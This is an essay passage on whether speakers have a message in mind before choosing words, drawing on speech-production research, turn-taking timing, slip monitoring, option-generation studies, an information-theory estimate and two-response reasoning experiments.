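In *Mental actions*, Carruthers argues that each shift of attention in a daydream is an action, even though it feels passive. He compares mind-wandering to strolling around an unfamiliar city with no destination, where each turn is still something the walker does. The walker can say that she turned to read a shop sign, but we don't notice what draws our attention in a daydream, and he thinks this is why daydreaming feels passive. He also holds that these shifts result from unconscious decisions, so calling them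 actions does not give the daydreamer any more say over where her thoughts go.

He also holds that decisions are passive, though most people would consider them the clearest case of mental action. When someone has to judge whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right, activity builds up in two competing groups of neurons, and on his view the decision is the moment when one of them reaches a threshold. This may be a good model of a choice between two buttons, but it is much less clear that it describes a choice between two jobs, where a person can spend a week deciding which questions to ask before she makes up her mind.

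## What speakers have in mind before they speak

After a friend invites you to dinner, you have less than a second to reply before they start to suspect a refusal. If you knew what you meant to say before you had the words, you must have worked it out in that time or while your friend was still talking. Psychologists have measured how long the steps of speaking take, though mostly with pictures, sums and quiz questions instead of invitations.

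### From message to sound

Levelt's model divides speaking into stages. To say "I'd love to, but I'm swamped", you would start with a goal, which is to turn down dinner on Friday without hurting your friend, and with material that serves the goal, such as how much work you have. Griffin calls this macroplanning. You can't say everything at once, so you then package some of the material into a message of one or two propositions. The message has no words or word order yet, but it takes account of what your friend already knows, which is presumably why you don't need to add "come to dinner on Friday" after "I'd love to".

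Next you find words and put them in grammatical order. Each word you know has a mental entry, which psychologists call a lemma, that records its meaning and grammar but not its sound. The idea of having too much work activates the lemmas for "swamped", "busy" and "snowed under" together, and the most active one goes into the sentence. Part of Griffin's evidence that words compete in this way is that people are slower to name a picture that about half of speakers call a couch and half a sofa than one that nearly everyone calls a baby.

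You then retrieve the sounds of "swamped", arrange them into a syllable, and move your lips, tongue and larynx to say it. Levelt also proposes that you monitor your speech with the system you use to understand other people. Because you can monitor silent speech too, you may catch a wrong word before you say it.

Slips of the tongue are the oldest evidence for these stages. Someone who means "chair" may say "couch", which has a related meaning, or "bear", which has a similar sound. If people found a word's meaning and sound in one step, the errors would probably not divide so neatly into these two kinds. The errors also suggest that something guides the search for a word, since a person who means "chair" rarely says "lime".

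Levelt thought the stages could overlap. Once part of a message is ready, you can start finding words for it while still working out the rest. The message-first account therefore requires you to have each part of the message in mind before you have the words for that part, but not to have the whole message in mind before you start speaking.

### Dennett's competing words

Levelt's model begins with a message and doesn't explain how the speaker came to have it. Levelt admitted this, writing that "where intentions come from is not a concern of this book". Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) complain in *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring* that most theories of speech production have the same gap.

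Dennett gave this point more weight in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), where he called the part of Levelt's model that composes messages "a homunculus with too much knowledge and responsibility", meaning a little person in the head who does the thinking that the theory was supposed to explain. If your message already specifies a kind refusal that mentions work, most of the composing happened before the part the model explains.

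In Dennett's alternative, many specialised processes, which he calls demons, compete for control of speech. Real Sciences calls the contest a "tournament of words". No demon can produce a speech act alone. Within milliseconds they produce variations on what you might say, and a "mind-set" limits which of them can succeed but does not fix the utterance in advance. You often learn exactly what you are saying only as you say it.

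In the dinner reply, the mind-set might contain tiredness, affection for your friend and a memory of the last dinner. "I'd love to" comes to mind easily because it is a stock phrase you have used hundreds of times. "Swamped" might beat the alternatives because you used it in two emails that afternoon. Together they amount to a refusal, although no part of your mind composed a refusal before the words came.

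One of Dennett's examples is a letter in which Bertrand Russell told Ottoline Morrell that he had not known he loved her until he heard himself telling her so. For an instant he wondered what he had said, and then he knew it was true. The story shows that a speaker's own words can surprise him, but it is less clear that Russell had no message in mind before he spoke. He may have meant to say that he loved her without having yet admitted it to himself.

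Lind and colleagues also describe a milder version by the psychologist Bernard Baars, in which speakers have a rough message in mind. They form several approximate plans that differ slightly in meaning, and semi-independent systems work out the details.

Dennett's and Levelt's models both involve competition, which in Levelt's is between lemmas. Dennett and Levelt disagree about whether words help determine what a speaker says or only how she says it. Dennett is right that Levelt doesn't explain where the message comes from, but this isn't evidence that speakers lack one. A message can arise without the speaker choosing it, so Dennett could be right about its origin and Levelt about how the speaker then puts it into words.

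Dennett's model also supports the selection account less than it seems to. In his model, possible utterances compete mostly outside awareness, so most of that competition is part of generation rather than conscious selection. Likewise, a speaker who finds out what she is saying by saying it has not consciously selected her words.

### Planning while the other person talks

Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, review what is known about the speed of conversation. The gap between one speaker and the next is typically about 200 milliseconds, roughly the length of a syllable. Yet people need about 600 milliseconds to start naming a picture of a familiar object, and the steps take roughly this long:

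| Step in naming a picture | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Recognising the object and settling on the concept | 175 |
| Choosing the word | 75 |
| Retrieving its sounds | 80 |
| Dividing the sounds into syllables | 125 |
| Preparing the movements, until speech starts | 145 |

People need about 1,500 milliseconds to describe a simple scene in a sentence, such as a boy kicking a ball. Such figures probably underestimate the time speakers usually need, because participants in most of the experiments practised with the pictures first. Griffin notes that without practice people often take more than 900 milliseconds to produce a single name.

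Most speakers must begin planning a reply before the other person has finished, because waiting for silence would take too long. Levinson and Torreira calculate that a listener needs about 200 milliseconds to recognise that the other person has stopped, since some consonants include almost that much silence. Choosing between two answers prepared in advance takes another 350, for a total of 550 milliseconds. But in the conversations they discuss, 70 to 82 percent of replies come within 500. *Human turn-taking development*, a 2025 review, cites an even shorter average gap, of 59 milliseconds, from a study of 24 languages.

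Bögels, Magyari and Levinson (2015), in *Neural signatures of response planning occur midway through an incoming question*, looked for this early planning in the brain. They asked Dutch speakers quiz questions in two versions. The answer is clear early in "Which character, also called 007, appears in the famous movies?" but only at the end of "Which character from the famous movies, is also called 007?" Participants answered about 300 milliseconds sooner after the early version. Electrodes on the scalp picked up a change in brain activity about half a second after the words that revealed the answer. In the early version, this change came on average 2.4 seconds before the question ended. The researchers traced the signal mainly to areas on the left side of the brain that other studies link to finding words and their sounds.

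The signal might have come from understanding the question rather than preparing an answer, so the researchers asked a second group to remember the same questions without answering them. This group's signal was smaller and seemed to come from other brain areas. But scalp electrodes give only rough estimates of location, and the two groups were different people. More than 90 percent of the second group also reported that they had automatically tried to retrieve the answers, much as people in the picture task silently named objects against instructions.

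People don't always start planning so early. In *Timing in Conversation*, Meyer (2023) describes an experiment she ran with Sjerps, in which participants heard someone describe the movements of four objects and then had to describe four others in the same way. They could see all the pictures from the start, but they usually looked at their own only when the other speaker was about to name the last object. Meyer suggests that people postpone planning when it would force them to hold a finished sentence in mind for a long time. Planning while listening is also slower and more error-prone, so waiting has some advantage. *Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking in question-answer sequences* (2023) suggests that people work out an answer early but delay preparing their tongue to say it.

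You probably had at least a second of warning before your friend's invitation ended, because you would have understood its purpose at the word "dinner". You may have had more time afterwards, because refusals tend to come late. Levinson and Torreira report that gaps of 700 milliseconds or more are associated with unwelcome replies, and listeners know this. In one of their examples, a caller asks a man whether he will be in the office on Monday, hears two seconds of silence and answers "Probably not" for him.

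So the speed of "I'm swamped" is poor evidence that no thought came before it. But the quiz is weak evidence for the message-first account. Knowing who 007 is comes very close to having the words "James Bond", and a signal that appears while someone finds those words doesn't show whether a gist came first.

### How much of the sentence is ready

Griffin reports a consensus that people rarely, if ever, plan a whole utterance before they start it. In her experiments, speakers who described a picture of bees stinging a man looked at the man for about a second before saying "A man", then looked at the bees while saying "is stung by". They could recognise the event within a few tenths of a second, so they apparently knew what had happened to the man before they retrieved the word for the bees.

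The same thing could have happened in the dinner reply. At seven syllables a second, the average speed that Levinson and Torreira give, the five syllables of "I'd love to, but I'm" last about 700 milliseconds. If you need about 600 to get from an idea to the start of a word, you could have begun to look for "swamped" just after you began to speak, and your friend would have heard no pause. You might even have started the sentence before you had thought of an excuse.

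*How Incremental Is Language Production?* (Ferreira and Swets, 2002) tested how far ahead people plan by having them add two-digit numbers aloud. Some participants gave only the sum, some said "Forty-three is the answer" and some said "The answer is forty-three". All three groups took about 2.3 seconds to start speaking on problems without carrying, and each took longer on harder problems, even though the last group could have started at once and done the arithmetic while saying "The answer is".

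In a second experiment, a bar on the screen shrank and a loud beep sounded when time ran out. People started speaking much sooner. Harder sums still delayed them, but now also made them speak for longer, which suggests that they were calculating as they talked. The haste did not make their answers less accurate, according to *Planning to be incremental*, a 2025 study of how people describe scenes. Ferreira and Swets conclude that speakers can control how far ahead they plan, depending on the situation.

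Someone who says "The answer is" before working out the number doesn't yet know how her sentence will end, but she already has a message in mind. She knows she is about to state the sum of the two numbers on the screen, and only one result of the calculation will satisfy her. Like the person in Seli's post-office example, she can aim at an answer she doesn't have yet.

### Neurons that carry the next word

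Khanna, Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Single-neuronal elements of speech production in humans*, recorded 272 neurons in the left prefrontal cortex of five people who were awake for surgery to implant a brain stimulator. The patients had to come up with words themselves instead of repeating what they heard. In the half second before a word, the activity of nearly half the neurons reflected which kinds of sound the word would contain. Given the whole population's activity before two words, only one of which contained a given kind of sound, a computer model would have picked the right word about three times in four.

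Information about the word's parts, such as the "re-" in "retry", peaked about 400 milliseconds before the patient spoke, followed by information about sounds at about 200 milliseconds and syllables at about 70. The estimates for word parts and syllables are uncertain by more than 60 milliseconds. Levelt's theory predicts this order. In three of the patients, the researchers also recorded neurons during listening. The neurons that responded to speech sounds were mostly different from those active during planning, so the planning signal was not just a response to hearing speech.

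A newer study by Krasa, Kunz and colleagues (2026), *Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words*, found that the brain prepares a whole word at once. The two participants' speech was impaired by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerves that control movement. They heard nonsense words built from a few consonants and one vowel, waited for a signal and then tried to say them. During the wait, activity in premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, already reflected all three consonants and the length of the word. When the participants had to say more than one word, the activity mostly reflected the first.

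If ordinary conversation works the same way, the movements for "swamped" were not yet ready when you said "I'd". This agrees with the eye movements in Griffin's experiments, but it doesn't show whether you had already planned the message. The two participants were repeating nonsense, so they had no message to plan, and Khanna and colleagues did not test how their patients retrieved meanings or ordered words into sentences. The recordings cover only the last half second of producing speech, and the dispute is about the first step, planning the message.

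### A word on the tip of the tongue

Word retrieval sometimes stops partway. Griffin gives the example of the question "What do you call a word that is spelled the same forward and backward?" Many people know that such a word exists and that they know it, but cannot produce "palindrome". They may know its first sound or how many syllables it has. Italian speakers who cannot find the word for "pen" usually know that it is feminine. Telling people more about the word's meaning helps them little or not at all, but giving them some of its sounds helps a lot.

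Levelt's model easily explains what happens when a speaker has a word on the tip of her tongue: she has the concept and the lemma and lacks only the sounds. This is harder to explain if what we mean takes shape through the words that win the competition to be spoken, because she means something definite before she finds the word. If she is searching for "palindrome", "anagram" may come to mind, and she rejects it immediately. Dennett could answer that her mind-set keeps "anagram" from winning, but a mind-set precise enough to reject "anagram" and accept "palindrome" does the same job as the message in Levelt's model.

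In the laboratory, the experimenter's question supplies the meaning, but people also get into the tip-of-the-tongue state on their own, for instance when they picture an actor's face and cannot find the name. These cases involve single words, though, mostly names and rare words. A person can know which actor she means without having decided what to say about him.

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James wrote that the gap left by a forgotten name is more than an absence, because we can reject wrong names at once and the gap for one name feels different from the gap for another. He thought that something similar precedes whole sentences. Before we say a thing, we have an intention to say it that is distinct from every other intention, although it contains hardly any images of words or things. When the words come, the intention "welcomes them successively and calls them right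 if they agree with it", and it rejects the others. James guessed that a good third of mental life consists of such glimpses of thoughts not yet put into words.

His only evidence was introspection, which he pointed out is hard to check because if you dwell on the intention, the words arrive and replace it. But a century later, Hurlburt's participants reported thoughts without words or images that are much like what he described, and they had not set out to find them.

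### Sentences without endings and rehearsed talks

According to Lind and colleagues, the linguist Per Linell holds that in normal conversation we mostly start to speak without knowing precisely what we are going to say, and that our intentions become clearer as we put them into words. We may still know part of the message in advance. You could say "I'd love to, but" knowing that you would refuse without knowing what excuse you would give. Having said "but", you would then have to come up with one.

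You might instead have said "I'd love to" out of habit, before deciding anything, and then continued with "what time?" as easily as "but I'm swamped". Dennett's model would fit that reply much better than Levelt's. Your friend would hear no difference between the two cases, and the eye-movement and timing studies cannot show which one occurred.

By contrast, someone giving a rehearsed talk has the words before she walks on stage. People can hold a prepared utterance in memory and start saying it very quickly. Meyer describes an experiment by Donders, about 150 years ago, in which people who knew in advance which syllable they would repeat started to say it about 200 milliseconds after hearing it end. If you had expected the invitation, you might have had "I'm swamped" ready in the same way.

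Speakers can say rehearsed words without forming a new message. A lecturer who has given a talk twenty times can recite the opening while wondering whether the next slide will load. The words presumably came from a message when she wrote them, but she may not have that message in mind as she speaks. To account for this, Levelt's model would need a direct route from memory to sound.

Most speakers rehearse an outline and perhaps a few sentences, then find the rest of the words as they speak. Someone who gives the same talk to several audiences will word it differently each time but make the same points, even one that isn't on her slides. If the selected words determined what she meant, her points should change with the wording. It seems more likely that she remembers the points and finds new words for them each time.

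### How specific the message has to be

The selection account is compatible with speakers having something in mind before the words come, as they do when they reply to an invitation. This is a problem for the account only if what they have in mind is specific enough to guide their words, and these messages can be more or less specific.

Suppose a friend invites you to dinner on Friday, and all you have in mind before you answer is that it's your turn to speak. "I'd love to", "Friday's difficult", "Not again" and "What time?" would all do, so your reply would have to be settled by a choice among sentences, as the selection account holds. If you also wanted to get out of the dinner, that would rule out "What time?" but not "Not again", so the choice could still determine whether you hurt your friend's feelings. If you had "no, but kindly, and because of work" in mind, only paraphrases would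 be left. You might still choose "swamped" over "snowed under", but someone who says that conscious thought mostly consists of selection presumably means more than choosing between synonyms.

It also matters when the message affects what the speaker says. A specific message could guide the search so that mostly suitable words come up, or the speaker could use it only to reject unsuitable words after they come up. James's description fits either possibility. In the second case the selection account would be half right, since the sentences would arrive unguided and the thinker would then judge them, though by a standard she already had.

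Slips of the tongue are evidence that the message guides the search for words. They are near misses like "couch", and an unguided search should produce errors further from the intended meaning. Griffin also cites rates of only about one word or sound error per thousand words, and about one pause or "um" per twenty. If speakers were consciously rejecting most of a supply of unguided words, they should hesitate much more often. Selection could be faster and unconscious, as Dennett proposes, but then it is part of generation.

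The message a speaker has in mind can guide a sentence without containing everything the sentence conveys. Words often carry more detail than the speaker had in mind. If you say you were "swamped", the word suggests you were overwhelmed, though you may have meant only that you were busy. When you hear yourself say it, it may even strike you as truer than what you meant.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the experimenters usually supplied the message. A participant who sees bees stinging a man, or two numbers to add, has been given the thing to say, so nobody would expect her to discover it by talking. Griffin notes that researchers use pictures because they constrain what people say without giving them the words. The experiments are good evidence that a definite message guides words once a speaker has one, but much weaker evidence that people have a definite message when they chat.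 Linell may well be right that the message is often vague.

Suppose your friend had interrupted you after "I'd love to" and asked, "So that's a yes?" If you already meant to refuse, you could have said "no" immediately, so if you had to stop and think, you probably hadn't decided to refuse yet. This test is imperfect because the question might prompt you to decide, and half a second later you couldn't tell whether you had decided before or after it.

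## Choosing among possible sentences and holding them back

Suppose you had no definite message in mind when your friend invited you to dinner. Something still made you say "I'd love to, but I'm swamped" rather than "Not again". According to the selection claim, conscious thought does this by choosing among several candidates. But "selection" can refer to different events in a speaker's mind, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one as evidence for another.

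### Competition, veto and comparison

When "swamped" wins out over "busy" without your noticing, that competition is part of generation, because "busy" never came to mind as something you could accept or reject.

In a veto, a complete phrase such as "Not again" comes to mind, and you stop it before you say it. In a comparison, you have both "I'd love to, but I'm swamped" and "Friday's difficult" in mind and choose the first because it sounds warmer.

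The selection account is distinctive in claiming that several candidate sentences arise and conscious thought compares them and picks one. Evidence of frequent vetoes would support only the weaker view that sentences arise one at a time and conscious thought sometimes stops one. That view is close to the after-the-fact account, except that conscious thought doesn't always accept the first candidate.

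Larger units than words may also compete without the speaker knowing. *Speech errors*, a 1981 article, describes how Rudolf Meringer and Karl Mayer, who wrote an early classic on slips of the tongue, traced some slips to a second way of expressing the intended thought and others to a thought the speaker did not intend to express. Someone who says "I'm swizzy" may have blended "swamped" and "busy". When someone says "I'd love to sleep" but meant "I'd love to come", a different thought has entered the sentence. If whole thoughts can compete, unconscious competition might determine even the gist of a reply, as Dennett's tournament of words requires. But these intrusions count as slips only because the speaker meant to say something else.

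### Slips that people stop in time

To study slips of the tongue in the laboratory, psychologists have people silently read pairs of words such as "dog bone", "dust ball" and "dead bug", and then suddenly ask them to say a pair like "barn door" aloud. After reading several pairs in which the first word starts with D and the second with B, some people say "darn bore".

These slips form real words more often than expected by chance. *Lexical Bias in Phonological Speech Errors*, by Corley, Hartsuiker and Martensen, describes two explanations. Speakers may check what they are about to say and stop anything that isn't a word. In a 1975 experiment by Bernard Baars and colleagues, participants appeared to suppress nonsense slips only when the surrounding items included real words, as if people can switch the check on. Alternatively, the bias could come from competition, without any check. If activation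 flows back from sounds to words, a combination of sounds that happens to make a word gets extra support and is more likely to win.

Michael Motley, Carl Camden and Baars looked for more direct evidence in *Covert formulation and editing of anomalies in speech production* (1982). They chose word pairs for which the expected slip was obscene, such as "tool kits", which could become "cool tits". Participants made fewer of these slips than harmless ones. The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating and so with emotional arousal. It rose more on trials where an obscene slip was possible, even when participants correctly said "tool kits". It seems that people had silently formed the obscene phrase, reacted to it and then said the right one.

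This is good but not conclusive evidence that people can stop a phrase they have already formed. A word such as "tits" might have become active enough to cause a reaction without becoming part of any phrase. Skin conductance can also rise without the person knowing why, so the measurement doesn't establish that participants were aware of the phrase they avoided.

It would be a poor model for the selection account even if they were. The participants had the correct words in front of them, and the researchers had deliberately induced the wrong ones. The message-first account can much more easily explain stopping a slip when you know exactly what you should say than choosing among sentences without knowing what you want to say.

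### Inner listening or conflict

On Levelt's theory, speakers catch such slips by listening to themselves, with an outer loop for what they have said aloud and an inner loop for what they have only prepared. According to *Brain Structures and Cognitive Abilities Important for the Self-Monitoring of Speech Errors*, an advantage of the theory is that it needs no special error detector. A participant about to say "cool tits" would understand the phrase through the inner loop, recognise that she didn't intend it, and stop.

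Nozari, Dell and Schwartz proposed in 2011 that speakers catch errors in inner speech without listening to it. When you name a picture of a cat, "cat" is normally much more active than "dog". If the two are almost equally active, the wrong one has a good chance of winning, so the conflict between them is a warning. *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* describes this conflict as depending on how active the competing responses are. On this account, the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner side of the frontal lobes, assesses the conflict. Speakers can still use comprehension to catch errors they have already said aloud.

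Roelofs (2020), in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, defends inner listening against three arguments for the conflict account:

- If one system listened to both inner and spoken speech, the two should interfere with each other.
- Among people with aphasia, understanding speech and noticing one's own errors can come apart, so that a patient may be good at either one and bad at the other.
- The anterior cingulate cortex produces an electrical signal when people make errors in many kinds of tasks, and the signal supposedly doesn't depend on their being aware of the error.

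Roelofs, who developed the listening account with Levelt and Antje Meyer, finds none of these conclusive. In *Bilingual language interference initiates error detection*, Declerck, Lemhofer and Grainger tested a case in which the accounts make opposite predictions. They studied bilinguals who had to switch languages while producing sentences and sometimes used a word from the wrong one. Switching increases interference between the languages, so speakers should notice more of these errors if conflict alerts them. It also impairs comprehension, so they should notice fewer if they rely on listening. The researchers concluded from how often people corrected themselves that interference triggers detection, which supports the conflict account, at least for this kind of error.

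Neither theory gives the selection account much support, because neither requires the speaker to catch the error consciously. Nozari regarded conscious, deliberate processing as part of what inner listening means, but Roelofs rejects this in his reply, *On (Correctly Representing) Comprehension-Based Monitoring in Speaking*, and says the theory only requires speakers to use their comprehension system. If he is right, inner listening could stop a slip before the speaker knew about it.

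The theories differ on whether speakers need a message to catch their slips. If speakers catch slips by listening to their own speech, they must compare what they hear with what they meant, so they must have meant something. If the conflict account is correct, detecting a slip requires only a signal that two responses are close in strength, so catching one is no evidence that the speaker had a message.

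Neither theory was designed for cases like "Not again", where the phrase you stop isn't an error. It may be exactly what you think, with no close competitor and so little conflict, and you stop it because of how your friend would take it. Inner listening could explain this if understanding your own phrase includes imagining someone else hearing it. There is some evidence that people notice what they say silently. *Insights for speech production planning from errors in inner speech* (Dell and Oppenheim, 2012) reports that people notice slips in their inner speech when they recite tongue twisters silently. These slips are sometimes less sensitive to similarities between sounds than slips made aloud. Dell and Oppenheim conclude that silent speech carries less detail about articulation, but you wouldn't need that detail to notice that "Not again" is rude.

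So a veto can plausibly be conscious, and most people can probably remember one. The experiments on slips don't show how common such vetoes are, because they concern speech errors rather than second thoughts about whether to say something.

### How often the first option wins

Comparing sentences requires at least two candidates. The best counts of how many candidates come to mind are from studies of decisions about moves or meals, not sentences.

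In *Take The First*, Johnson and Raab (2003) asked players what the person with the ball should do in scenes from handball. Players gave the option that came to mind immediately, then any others they could think of, and finally the one they considered best. According to Buszard (2013), in *Examining the influence of acute instructional approaches*, 60 percent took their first option as their final decision. Those who came up with one or two options made more correct decisions than those who came up with five or six.

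Johnson and Raab explain this by proposing that experience leads skilled players to think of good options first, so searching longer mostly adds worse ones. As *Decision making in developing soccer players* describes their "take the first" rule, people in a familiar but loosely defined situation think of two or three options and pick the first without comparing them all.

Chess is a stricter test because experts and computers can rate every move. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, Medvegy and colleagues (2022) tested 34 players, including grandmasters, who thought of about three moves per position. The players often chose the first move they thought of, and the moves got worse from the first to the third.

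Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the experiment with 92 weaker players. Each had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to enter other candidates and four more minutes to work out the consequences and make a final choice. They averaged 2.2 candidates and kept their first move only 37 percent of the time, with 28 percent in tactical positions, where the best move depends on immediate threats, and 47 percent in strategic ones. Their first moves were not significantly better than their later ones, so taking the first option seems to be a good rule only for players with enough experience.

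Raab and colleagues also conclude that the intuitive choices were no worse than the deliberate ones. I am less sure, because experts gave an average rating of 2.32 to moves chosen under time pressure and 2.93 to moves chosen without it.

People doing these tasks are asked to look for alternatives, unlike people in ordinary conversation. Even so, they chose their first option in between a third and two thirds of decisions. In conversation, where replies usually come within half a second, people probably choose the first candidate more often than that. This favours the after-the-fact account over the selection account for quick replies. The slow decisions favour neither account, because many players changed their minds after working out what the opponent might do next, which involves more than choosing from a list.

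### Habit proposes, the situation decides

The study closest to the selection account is *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value* (2021). Morris, Phillips and colleagues asked about 600 people what meal they would request if someone offered to cook for them, and then which meals had come to mind, including any they had immediately rejected. People listed 3.7 meals on average, and those who had 20 extra seconds to decide listed about 0.7 more.

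The researchers then tried to separate what makes an option come to mind from what makes a person choose it. They told participants to imagine having to avoid moist, seedy or hard-to-chew food after dental surgery. Participants picked a dinner, listed the foods they had considered, and rated how much they liked each food in general and how well it suited the situation.

People liked 66 percent of the foods that came to mind more than average and 13 percent less than average. These foods were less well suited to the surgery, with 49 percent better than average for that situation and 33 percent worse. Of the foods people finally chose, 85 percent were better than average for the situation and 3 percent were worse. General liking mostly determined which foods came to mind, and people then chose among them by how well they suited the situation.

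People who like a food may eat it more often, so Morris and colleagues also ran a version in which they set the values. Participants learned to associate each month of the year with a number of points, and then had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. They knew the points were now irrelevant. Months that had earned more points were still somewhat more likely to come to mind, but the points had no detectable effect on which month people chose from those that came to mind.

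The habit of thinking of things we like is hard to reverse. When researchers asked people which meal they would least want, foods they liked kept coming to mind. This was over six times as likely as a disliked food coming to mind when people were looking for a meal they wanted.

A simulation suggests why a mind might work this way. An agent had 1,000 possible actions, and evaluating each one took time. Unless past experience was a perfect guide, the agent did best by using it to pick between 2 and 12 actions and evaluating only those. Evaluating every action was never the best strategy.

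In these experiments, candidates come to mind largely by habit and the person then chooses among them by a different standard, which is close to what the selection claim describes. But how well a food suited the situation also affected whether it came to mind, about a third as much as liking did, so what people thought of depended partly on the question they were trying to answer. Morris and colleagues also think that people usually alternate, generating a few options, evaluating them and deciding whether to look for more. All of this evidence depends on lists people made afterwards, when they could have forgotten a food they dismissed quickly or added one they thought of only while writing.

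The options were also foods, not sentences. Someone deciding between soup and scrambled eggs need not have composed a sentence about either.

### Dennett's two-stage model

Dennett (1978) proposed a similar division of labour decades earlier, in *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want*, but his purpose was to find a place for chance in human decisions that would not make them senseless. Libertarians about free will hold that earlier causes cannot fully determine free choices. A random event that settled the decision after a person had thought everything through would not help them, so Dennett put the chance earlier, in what comes to mind.

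His example is Jones, who has a week to choose between jobs at the University of Chicago and Swarthmore College. Considerations such as the salaries, the students and the teaching load occur to her. She dismisses some as irrelevant, consciously or not, and reasons from the rest to a decision for Swarthmore. After she phones to accept, another consideration occurs to her that would have made her choose Chicago. Nobody could have predicted her choice without knowing which considerations would occur to her in time, but either choice would have had a sensible explanation.

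Dennett supports the division with the poet Paul Valéry's remark that "it takes two to invent anything", one to make up combinations and the other to choose. Valéry thought that genius was mostly in the choosing. One of Dennett's reasons for liking the model is that it suits creatures who have to act before they can consider everything. He also admits that it doesn't need real chance, since a merely unpredictable generator, like a computer's random number generator, would work just as well.

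But Jones does much more than the selection account allows. Considerations arise in her mind, and instead of picking one she can keep five, give the teaching load twice the weight of the salary and add them up. She also decides when to stop, and Dennett thinks such decisions about the deliberation may contribute more to our sense of freedom than the final choice. She can change which considerations come up by asking herself what she would regret in ten years.

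The missing consideration is also a problem for Valéry's remark. Jones chose well from what she had, but skill in choosing can't make up for a consideration that never comes to mind.

### How much a choice can supply

Information theory gives a rough estimate of how much of what you say could come from choosing among finished sentences. It measures a choice in bits. Choosing between two equally likely options supplies one bit, and choosing among *n* supplies log₂(*n*), so one choice among four sentences supplies at most log₂(4) = 2 bits.

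To compare this with the information in a sentence, we need to know how predictable English is. Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) measured this by having a person guess a text one letter at a time. With the preceding 100 letters visible, the person's first guess was right 80 times out of 100. Shannon imagined an identical twin who would guess in the same way, and so could recover the whole text from a list of how many guesses each letter took. Since most of the counts are "1", the list contains little information. He estimated it at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, counting spaces as letters. Mahoney's *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* later narrowed this to 1.1 bits or less.

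"I'd love to come on Friday but I'm completely swamped at work" has twelve words and 60 characters, counting one space per word and ignoring the apostrophes. At Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, it holds about 36 to 78 bits (author's calculation).

| What the speaker chooses | Most it can supply | Share of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to say one finished sentence | 1 bit | 1 to 3 percent |
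| One of four finished sentences | 2 bits | 3 to 6 percent |
| One of four words, twelve times over | 24 bits | 31 to 67 percent |

Supplying all 36 bits by choosing among finished sentences would take about 69 billion candidates. The same limit applies to software that has a language model write several complete answers and keeps the best.

A real choice would supply less information. If a speaker chose the first of the four sentences 60 percent of the time and the others equally often, the choice would supply about 1.6 bits. The sentence itself probably also holds less information than Shannon's range implies, because he used a biography of Thomas Jefferson, and a polite refusal is more predictable. But even if the sentence held only 18 bits, choosing it from four would supply at most a ninth of them.

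Choosing at every word could supply much more information, and would supply it where text is hardest to predict, since Shannon found that people's guesses at the next letter went wrong mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables. But the sentence takes about two seconds to say, and nobody consciously compares four words twelve times in that time. If speakers do choose at every word, they do it through the unconscious competition that produces "swamped" instead of "busy".

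A defender of the selection account could accept all this, since the account already holds that conscious thought does little and generation does the rest. The calculation doesn't favor the message-first account either. The message "No, but kindly, and because of work" might take five bits to specify, one for the refusal, one for the kindness and three for choosing work from eight possible excuses. On either account, most of the information in the resulting sentence is wording that nobody consciously decides on. The calculation does rule out the stronger view that most of what we say comes from choosing among a few ready-made sentences.

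The number of bits also doesn't measure how much a choice matters. If you hold back one sentence in twenty, each decision to speak or hold back supplies less than a third of a bit on average. But holding back a remark like "Not again" may be the most important thing you do in a conversation.

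## Whether reasons come before an answer or after it

If you held back "Not again" because it would have hurt your friend, you had a reason before you replied. The timing claim is that people usually reach an answer first and find reasons for it later. This could be because thinking a question over rarely changes the answer, or because people don't notice what moves them and have to work it out afterwards, as you may have done when your sister asked about Friday. Psychologists mostly test the first explanation with problems that have a correct answer, and the second with choices between things to buy, rent or watch.

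### A fast answer and a considered one

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so the ball costs five cents. Most people say ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

The usual explanation of the bat-and-ball problem, popularised by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, is that everyone first thinks of "ten cents" and those who answer correctly have then corrected themselves. Response times seem to fit this explanation. *Slower is not always better*, a study of a short test that includes the problem, found that people who gave the right answer took longer than people who said ten cents. But as Bago and De Neys (2017) point out in *Fast logic?*, someone who is slow and right may never have considered the wrong answer. To find out whether people changed their minds, researchers need to record their first answers as well as their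 final ones.

In the two-response method, which Valerie Thompson and colleagues used in 2011, participants answer a problem with whatever comes to mind first, then see it again and take as long as they like over a final answer. Telling people to be quick may not stop them from thinking, so Bago and De Neys made thinking difficult. In one experiment, participants had three seconds for the first answer, because people in a separate test had needed nearly that long just to read the question and click on an option. In another, they memorised a pattern of four dots in a grid and kept it in mind while answering, which occupies the short-term memory that step-by-step reasoning needs. A further experiment combined the deadline with the memory task.

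Some of the problems set a stereotype against a proportion. Suppose that 995 IT technicians and five boxers attend an event, and all you know about one of the guests is that the person is strong. "Strong" suggests a boxer, but the numbers favour a technician. Other problems were syllogisms with a believable conclusion that doesn't follow, such as "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Roses are flowers." Bago and De Neys counted how often each combination of answers occurred, averaged over four experiments:

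| Fast answer | Considered answer | Stereotype problems | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Right | Right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right | Wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

Most often, participants gave a wrong answer at the fast stage and kept it when given unlimited extra time. Of the correct final answers, 75 percent on the stereotype problems and 88 percent on the syllogisms were already correct at the fast stage. Neither the deadline nor the dots made correct fast answers less common.

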